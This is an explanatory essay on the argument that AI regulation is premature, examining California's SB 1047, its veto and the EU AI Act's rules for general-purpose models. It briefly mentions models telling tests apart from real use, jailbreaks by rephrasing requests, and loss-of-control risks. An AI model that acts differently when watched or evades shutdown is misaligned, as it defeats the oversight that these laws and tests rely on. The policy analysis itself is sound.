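# The claim that AI regulation is premature until the science matures

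## What the claim says and which bill made it prominent

In recent years, lawmakers in several countries have drafted rules for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A common objection is that lawmakers should not bind these developers until researchers know what dangers the models pose, how to measure those dangers, and which precautions reduce them. The objection became prominent in 2024, during the fight over the California bill SB 1047. Critics of the European Union's AI Act have made a similar case against its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products.

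*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. The report says that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but that waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". The report, a survey of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, recommends no policy, although its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had publicly backed SB 1047. Its wording doesn't establish which risk is larger, and the answer depends partly on which piece of the science is missing.

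### Three things "immature science" can mean

Hazard science is knowledge of whether and how AI systems cause a given harm. Bengio and colleagues describe it as uneven. There is now robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while for risks from future abilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Someone who finds the hazard science too thin has a reason to oppose a law that assumes the harm occurs, such as a ban with no other justification. But that reason applies only to the harm in question, so doubt about AI-assisted bioweapons doesn't justify delaying a law on AI-assisted fraud.

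Measurement science, meaning the tests that show how dangerous a particular system is, can be weak even where nobody doubts the hazard. The report identifies an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A legislature would therefore be unwise to make release depend on a test score, because a pass would prove little. It could still order developers to run tests and publish the results, or make them liable for harm afterwards. Weak measurement can also be a reason for more precautions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

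Safeguard science is knowledge of which precautions reduce the danger, and by how much. The report finds that progress has been made but large gaps remain. Attacks on models have become harder, yet users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. These gaps are a good reason not to write a particular technique into law, since it may turn out not to work, but a poor reason to leave developers alone. If the hazard is well established and no known precaution is good enough, a lawmaker could reasonably choose the strictest option, which is to make the developer hold the model back.

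### Rules on what developers do and rules on how they do it

How much evidence a law needs also depends on the kind of law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. A regulator needs some evidence of harm to justify the ban, but it can require the label long before anyone has settled whether the ingredient is bad for people.

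Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to postpone substantive rules. They see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules can produce the missing knowledge. The distinction is useful, but some rules blur it. A duty to test a model is a process rule, but it becomes close to a ban if the developer may not release the model until the results satisfy an official. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rules, so "premature" could fairly describe some of its clauses but not others.

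### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the duties of a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

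This kind of legal trigger is a compute threshold, used in place of a measurement of danger that nobody can yet make well. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that computing power can be a poor proxy for danger, but think it may be the only tenable one until government agencies can evaluate the systems themselves.

The duties concerned "critical harms", of which the text listed four:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
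- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

These harms were speculative in that people had inferred them from trends, tests or argument and had not seen them happen. The legislature narrowed them by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm involving other software if the model had not materially contributed to what that software did. These exclusions were a version of marginal risk, the danger an AI system adds to what people could already do with existing tools.

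Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The shutdown had to cover the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies held by others. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and specify when the developer would shut the model down. The developer also had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and give the state attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Yearly independent audits would have begun in 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters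 that determine how it responds.

Nearly all of this was process regulation. The clear exception was a prohibition on releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. That clause depended on the science more than any other, because someone had to decide which risks were unreasonable. On the related question of whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the bill let courts consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how its practice compared with that of developers of similarly powerful models. Developers also had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was still writing it when the bill reached the governor.

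The bill let the attorney general enforce it by suing for damages and court orders. Civil penalties applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

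A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations that kept the law up to date. Its members would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, one person from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. From 2027, a state agency would have had to revise the compute thresholds every year based on technical developments and the scientific literature. The legislature had therefore made some allowance for immature science, but yearly revisions might have been too slow, and the $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation.

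### From introduction to veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. According to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, and the text went through ten amended versions in the legislature.

The largest late changes came in August. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the perspective of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that could have charged fees under an early draft, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency. The board grew from five members to nine. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their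 models were safe. The amendments also removed the penalty for perjury and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk.

One smaller amendment bears directly on measurement science. Earlier versions required developers to specify their tests before training started, but the final text required a record of specific tests before deployment. Calvin explains that the requirement changed because testing can be iterative and developers might be unable to name the tests in advance. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought the August changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass.

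The Assembly approved the amended bill on 28 August. The vote was 48 to 16 according to the bill history, though Senator Scott Wiener's office announced it that day as 49 to 15. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day, 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two prominent California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Elon Musk and the AI company Anthropic as cautious supporters. Anthropic had suggested amendments, some of which Wiener adopted, and said its own work with biodefence and cyber experts showed a trend towards serious misuse.

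Only some of the opponents argued from immature science. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the companies mostly objected that the bill should have regulated harmful uses instead of the making of models. OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter, and Li worried about open-source development. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the requirements premature because the science of AI safety was underdeveloped. In his veto message, Newsom made a related demand for empirical evidence.

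### Never, later, or something else first

People who call a rule premature may want any of three things. Some want no such law at any date. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentions people who say "there's no problem here to solve" and says he disagrees with them. No finding about measurement or safeguards would change the mind of someone who holds that view, because their objection doesn't depend on the state of the science.

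Others want lawmakers to regulate later. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in a 2024 post (quoted by Casper and colleagues) that government should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI relative to existing computer systems. If nobody can say what would count as understanding those risks, this condition would postpone regulation indefinitely.

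Lofgren's complaint that the bill addressed hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable ones belongs to neither camp. She wanted regulation to address misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes and job losses first, which is compatible with passing AI laws immediately. Her complaint also assumes that legislators have to take up these subjects one at a time. Wiener replied that other bills already dealt with many of the harms she named, and the law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent to the governor that session, on subjects from deepfake nudes to election tampering.

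Newsom's own position is harder to place. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he left open a California-only law if it was based on evidence and science. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. He therefore rejected "never" and acted on "something else first". For frontier models he asked for "later", on the condition that an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities inform the law. He did not say what result of that analysis would be enough.

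## The case for waiting

Newsom asked for better evidence but did not explain why the public would be safe while researchers gathered it. Other opponents of SB 1047 tried to, and their arguments together make a case with five premises, although no single opponent states all five.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Current models cannot cause a catastrophe | Trials that compare what people can do with and without a model |
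| The tests and standards that the law relies on do not exist | What standards bodies have published, and how well test results predict behaviour in use |
| Rules written now will be badly aimed and costly | Whether the rules cover the models that turn out to be dangerous, and whether developers withhold products because of them |
| Evidence of danger will come before a catastrophe | How much warning earlier dangerous abilities gave |
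| Lawmakers will then act and write a better law | What legislatures did after earlier warnings |

All five claims are empirical. Anyone who concludes from them that regulation should wait must also judge how much lost innovation is worth accepting to lower a small chance of mass casualties, so two people could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about the bill.

### What current models add to existing dangers

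Dean Ball wrote in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the models then available were not dangerous and that most supporters of SB 1047 basically agreed. The bill would not have applied to any model the public could use at the time, and its supporters were worried about later ones.

Lofgren was more careful, writing to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The trade group NetChoice (2024) and seven other organisations went further in a letter to Newsom, calling the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a model to cause mass casualties. That record is weak evidence either way, because one would expect it both if the models could not help an attacker and if they could but no capable attacker had yet tried.

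Lofgren cited Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, for support. The paper sets out a framework for judging the marginal risk of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Marginal risk is the risk these models add compared with a baseline, such as older technology or closed models. A chatbot that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

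The framework, which borrows from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk that already exists, describes the defences that already exist, looks for evidence of what the model adds, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases:

- **Fake sexual images of real people.** Photoshop had long made such images possible, and one automated Telegram account had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. Open models let people without special skills make images of a chosen person, and some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can recall them. The marginal risk was considerable.
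- **Automated searches for software flaws.** Attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could use the new models too. The marginal risk was low, on the assumption that defenders kept better access to the tools and that improving models did not upset the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to demonstrate a higher risk. They also pointed to two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Lofgren could therefore fairly cite the paper to show that evidence was limited. But the paper doesn't show that the risk was low for every kind of misuse, and its framework leaves out "unknown unknowns", dangers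 nobody has thought of yet.

Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argued that new rules should depend on an understanding of marginal risk, but he defined the term differently from Kapoor and colleagues. He meant a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms did. If a model doubled the amount of successful email fraud, Kapoor and colleagues would count the increase as marginal risk, but Casado might not, because email fraud isn't new.

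Casado also cited past false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others had feared that deepfakes would sway the 2024 US presidential election, but he had seen no meaningful example of it. These cases are a reason to discount confident predictions, including those about catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about the particular harms in SB 1047, since neither involved weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

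Estimates of added risk also depend on the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and with closed models, and treats the added risk as minimal if the abilities are already cheap and easy to get. If analysts compare each release only with the models just before it, every step can look small while the total danger grows. According to the framework, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with any baseline, so two years after Casado's article the evidence he asked for was mostly still missing.

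Of the five claims, the claim that current models are safe has held up worst, because "current" now refers to different models. Developers' precautions against biological misuse in 2025 were an early sign that it was weakening. In the spring of 2026, Faster, Please!'s *Regulate AI now—or else?* recounted The Economist's view that Washington was abandoning its hands-off approach after the release of Mythos, a model able to expose software vulnerabilities. Ball wrote in 2024 that he would not necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon, and his case for waiting depends much more on what would happen after it did.

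### Tests and standards that did not exist

When Lofgren called the science underdeveloped, she was referring mainly to measurement. Developers had no standardised test for determining with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm. Yet the bill, as she read it, required them to follow guidance that neither industry nor the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written, and made their liability depend on it.

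Lofgren was right about the tests, but her objection to the guidance is weaker. NIST had issued a detailed draft in July, as Wiener pointed out in his reply, and the final bill only required developers to consider the federal guidance. Wiener also argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. That seems too strong, since standards do get settled in many fields, but Lofgren didn't say how clear they would have to be to satisfy her. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, though she supported its whistleblower protections and its plans for public computing resources.

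An *Open Letter* urging Newsom to veto the bill made similar complaints in September 2024. Three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, head the list of 228 signatories, though company founders, engineers and investors far outnumber the academics. The signatories wanted regulation "grounded in evidence" that would concretely make AI safer, and wrote that SB 1047 met neither condition. One of them, Eric Auld of Together AI, added that nobody yet knew the appropriate safety standards and that they probably differed between applications.

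Neil Chilson, a policy researcher at the Abundance Institute, argued in his comment on the letter that a law could make immature science worse. Because courts could judge a developer's care partly by what its competitors do, a cautious lawyer would advise doing what everyone else does. A developer who tried a new and possibly better safeguard would stand out if something went wrong, so the whole industry might settle on the methods of 2024. This is a good argument about incentives, although ordinary negligence law already creates some of the same pressure.

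### Bad aim and its costs

Newsom objected mostly to how the bill chose which systems to regulate. He said it picked out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that covering only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so strict standards would apply to a large system even when it performed the most basic functions.

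If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a size threshold would leave some dangerous models unregulated. That is a reason to draw the line elsewhere, but waiting helps only if lawmakers can expect to learn where to draw it. Newsom evidently expected this, because he pointed to federal guidance then in preparation and to his own agencies' studies of how AI might threaten California's infrastructure.

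Most of the harm that critics predicted would fall on people the bill did not regulate. Fortune (2024) quoted Fei-Fei Li's warning that it would hurt smaller developers who were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Most of these developers fell below the bill's cost threshold, but Lofgren argued that it would hurt them indirectly. Small companies build on advanced models that large companies give away, and she said a large company would stop giving models away if the law made it liable for what strangers did with them. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

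The worry about liability is plausible. The worry about the off switch is much less so, because a small company would run its own downloaded copy, which the shutdown duty did not cover. As evidence that companies respond to rules in this way, Lofgren noted that Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe. But that decision concerned different rules, and Meta may have had other reasons for it. She also cited a July 2024 report by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being.

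NetChoice and its co-signatories found a smaller fault that is easier to verify. The bill measured training cost by the average market price of cloud computing, but that average is hard to establish because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. A developer near the $100 million line might not have known whether the law applied to it. Mistakes like this support waiting only if they take time to fix, and a drafter could have fixed this one quickly.

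### Ball's three conditions

The complaints about tests and costs would justify delay only if delay is reasonably safe. Ball is the one who argued for this at length. He maintained that anyone who thinks waiting for evidence means waiting too long must believe all of the following:

1. Models will leap from being unable to cause much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled.
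3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the leap most believable for cyberattacks. Their damage depends on the value of the target as much as on the attacker's skill, so a modest gain in ability could open up a valuable, poorly defended target. He thought people somewhat overrated the biological risk, because making a weapon takes equipment and many practical steps as well as information, but he accepted that a model could give a motivated group meaningful help.

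Loss of control could happen in any of four ways. First, a developer might openly release a catastrophically capable model from the start. Ball considered this highly unlikely, because such a model would cost billions of dollars and its owner would have to be a fanatic. Second, the developer of a closed model might fail to supervise it. Ball answered that companies can monitor how customers use their models and had already cut off malicious users, though he admitted that no good statistics showed how quickly they did so. Third, Meta or Mistral, which publish open models, might copy a dangerous closed model and release the copy. He thought their investors and public scrutiny would prevent that. Fourth, a hostile state or group might train such a model for itself, and a lawsuit by California's attorney general would do little to deter it.

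Ball argued that governments would not stand by, citing the pandemic, when the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks. He thought the government could seize the computers and intellectual property of every leading AI company under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. California's legislature had almost passed SB 1047 without any evidence that AI had catastrophic abilities, so he expected it to move quickly once there was such evidence.

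The danger looks remote because it requires all three conditions at once. Ball gives no probabilities, but if each condition had a one-in-two chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. If they tended to occur together, it could be as high as one in two. Some dependence is likely, since a sudden leap in ability would leave companies less time to build controls and lawmakers less time to notice.

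The third condition is also stronger than Ball's opponents need. A law could arrive too late even if lawmakers were alarmed rather than indifferent, because drafting, passing and enforcing it could take longer than the danger allows. Ball conceded that government had struggled with slow-moving problems such as the federal debt. People can check the prediction in each condition against what has happened since 2024, whereas most arguments on either side of the SB 1047 debate offered no prediction to check.

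Newsom's statement that California should not wait for a major catastrophe is compatible with Ball's position. Ball wanted to wait for evidence that models could do catastrophic harm, which he expected to see before such harm occurred. Waiting for actual casualties is a different and much riskier position. NetChoice comes close to it in its letter, where it dismisses the harms for lack of a real-world example.

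### Would a later law be better?

Ball expected that waiting would let lawmakers aim at the risks that had proved most likely, instead of "stabbing in the dark", and that Congress might act in place of a single state. Lofgren also preferred federal action. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she wanted any framework to rest on empirical data and said that Congress and the administration were already acting.

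Ball's evidence that a government would act quickly also suggests that it would legislate badly. He wrote that a threatened government "tends to lash out aggressively", and a legislature reacting that way is unlikely to write the precise, proportionate law that would justify waiting. Waiting works only if the warning is alarming enough to make lawmakers act but mild enough to leave them time to think.

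Some people who are friendly to the industry share this concern. According to Faster, Please!, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that regulation was inevitable and that delay would only make it worse, because panic would shape the later law. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the marginal-risk paper, take a related view in AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They oppose extraordinary measures such as limits on what companies may release, and want governments to invest in society's ability to withstand misuse. They warn that if governments neglect that work, extraordinary measures may follow anyway and be more onerous and less effective. On this view, waiting is defensible only if governments use the time to prepare for misuse.

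### The argument in 2026

People made the case for waiting again in July 2026, during a debate about jobs and growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by leading economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, who urged preparation for an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied on X that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

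On a Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane said that economists should start from a presumption that markets work. Anyone who wants a regulation should document a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. He thought the statement had not done this. He argued that new technologies had always destroyed some jobs and created others, and that government could respond to any trouble AI caused in the labour market as it appeared. Acting earlier on vague fears did harm, in his view, and he blamed such fears for holding back nuclear power and genetically modified crops for a generation. He also thought large AI companies had a motive to support regulation, because it would protect their investments from new competitors.

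Waiting works fairly well for jobs. Unemployment rises over months, statisticians measure it, and governments can compensate people who lose work. Waiting works badly for the harms in SB 1047. Cochrane observed that early aeroplanes were dangerous and that nobody needed a regulator to tell Orville Wright how to set his flaps, but aviation could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people. The harms in SB 1047 do involve a market failure, since an attack that kills bystanders who never bought or used the model is a standard example of what economists call an externality. When asked about risks, Cochrane himself ranked unknown unknowns well above cyberattacks, and waiting offers the least protection against dangers nobody has foreseen.

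An engineer's version, *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, followed in October, signed only "prof serious" (2026). The writer is probably Sir Anthony Finkelstein, though the essay doesn't confirm it. The author describes himself as a chartered engineer who works on complex software, and his blog covers universities and national security. This fits Finkelstein, whom the Royal Society's *Professor Sir Anthony Finkelstein Kt CBE FREng FRS* describes as a former chief scientific adviser for national security to the British government and the president of City St George's, University of London.

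The essay accepts engineering codes and even criminal penalties, as well as precautions where a failure has a credible technical basis. It objects to rules that rest on conjecture. Such rules can restrict the experiments people need to understand a risk, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify the rules. They can also shape how engineers design a young technology, and repealing a rule is much easier than rebuilding an industry's systems.

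Regulation could block the research needed to regulate well, but that depends on the rule. A ban on training large models would prevent anyone from studying them. A ban on release would still allow laboratory tests, but it would cut off evidence about how ordinary people use a model. A duty to test and report, which made up much of SB 1047, would add to what people know, unless the cost led developers to build or release less.

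Instead of early restrictions, prof serious proposes an observatory, a body with the technical staff to watch how people use a technology and detect harm as it emerges. It would need access to data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a way for affected people to raise problems. It would also need a direct route to authorities who could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Those authorities could act on evidence from tests and near misses, without waiting for injuries.

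This fills a gap in Ball's argument, because evidence of danger gives lawmakers warning only if somebody collects it and passes it on. A government that wanted such an observatory while it waited would probably have to legislate for it before the science was settled, because companies do not reliably volunteer embarrassing data and no agency can restrict a product without legal authority. SB 1047's duty to report safety incidents would have supplied part of what the observatory needs.

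## The European version of the argument

The European Union has already put a duty to report serious incidents into law through the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies to foreign companies as well as European ones. While opponents of SB 1047 argued largely from a lack of evidence of harm, the Act's European critics have relied more on the lack of technical standards and official guidance that would show companies how to comply.

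### What model developers must do

Under the Act, a company that develops a model and offers it in the EU is a provider. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give regulators that documentation on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. A provider that releases its model, including the weights, under an open licence doesn't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or the explanation for those companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

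The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *Article 51* (European Commission edition) presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold, and it must update the threshold when technology makes it outdated.

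Providers of these models have further duties, which the news site Arab48 describes in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, then assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. Most of these duties regulate process. The duty to reduce risks comes closest to a substantive rule, because a developer that cannot reduce a risk far enough may have to withhold the model.

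The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how a developer should decide that a risk is acceptable. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to fill that gap, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. A company that follows it first writes down how it will manage such risks. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them, and compares the results with criteria it set in advance. If a risk fails the criteria, the company adds safeguards or delays the release. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, and keeps track of serious incidents afterwards.

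The Code therefore makes some allowance for weak measurement science, since no official has to choose a pass mark. The drawback is that the supervised company makes many of the important judgements itself.

Providers may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Lawmakers evidently expected the duties to apply before the standards were finished, and provided the Code as a substitute.

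### From missing evidence to missing instructions

In 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus signed an open letter against its planned rules for generative AI. They mostly feared for Europe's competitiveness, but they also wrote that people knew very little about the technology's real risks and uses. They therefore wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body that could adapt them. Critics in California made a similar argument a year later, although the executives were asking for a more flexible law rather than no law.

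Later in 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish technical descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. They thought the risk came from particular applications, which the law could regulate, and that nobody had yet tested the proposed rules for models. A period of self-regulation could have shown which methods worked, but only at companies willing to try them and share the results. The final Act was a compromise, with binding duties and a voluntary code on how to carry them out.

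When experts drafted the Code, companies and trade groups pressed for a narrower list of systemic risks, which raised the question of evidence again. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks now in scope include loss of control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Loss of control was probably the easiest of these to call speculative in 2025, but a developer that finds the risk negligible can say so in its assessment.

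By the summer of 2025 the dispute was mainly about timing. The duties for model providers were due to take effect on 2 August. About a month before, with the Code still unpublished, executives from Airbus, ASML, Mistral and other European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act. They wanted a pause for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, so that companies could prepare and lawmakers could simplify the rules. The Commission refused, and the duties took effect on schedule.

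The executives had a fair complaint. Companies received the Code 23 days before the duties applied, and the Commission's guidelines on who had to comply 15 days before, going by the adoption date in DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

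But the Commission could not fine a model provider for another year, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision during that first year as very cooperative. His firm represents model providers, so he had little reason to flatter the regulator.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Even if Meta was right, its complaint about the Code was not a reason to delay the law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter. So many signatures suggest that the Code's steps are feasible, although some companies may have signed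 mainly because it was the easiest way to lower their legal risk.

Better evidence of danger would resolve most of Lofgren's complaint about SB 1047, but it would do little for a European company that already accepts that the danger is real and doesn't know which tests the regulator will recognise. Standards can also be late for reasons that more research wouldn't fix, such as slow committees.

### What the Omnibus postponed

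The campaign for a pause partly succeeded a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which are defined by their use, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

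| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

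When it proposed the change, the European Commission wrote that its consultations had revealed problems that "could jeopardise the effective entry into application of key provisions". Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the official reasons as late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

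The standards may be late partly because they involve hard technical questions, such as how to measure bias in a hiring system. But those questions don't explain why a government hasn't named an office. The Omnibus is therefore good evidence that the EU was unprepared, but much weaker evidence that the science was too immature for a law.

In the final text, lawmakers also replaced the proposed conditional delay with fixed dates only. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the original proposal, which tied the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and set December 2027 as the latest date for the first group. Unlike Casado's condition about marginal risks, a fixed date cannot delay the rules indefinitely, but it can arrive before the standards are finished.

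Some effects of the delay will continue after it ends. The Act generally covers a high-risk system placed on the market before the new date only if the system's design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in 2027 may therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the old timetable.

The result is almost the reverse of what Lofgren wanted in California. She put discrimination ahead of hypothetical catastrophes, but the EU postponed its rules on AI in hiring and credit and kept those on loss of control and weapons. One likely reason is that model providers had the Code to guide them and companies with high-risk systems had nothing comparable. The Omnibus did move faster on one undisputed harm by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, a ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times'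 *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to order model providers to reduce risks, hand over documents, and give it access to their models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

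Civil society groups and researchers urged the Commission in a letter to use these powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She worried that they would neglect biological risks and loss of control because there had been no visible warning. She also pointed out how few people worked on enforcement. The AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

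The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that roughly ten companies received questions about safety and roughly twenty about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the copyright group at more than 30 and explains that these companies had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

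Those companies can hardly blame a lack of guidance, since the Act provides for an official template for the summary. Some may have had only older models, for which the compliance deadline had not yet passed.

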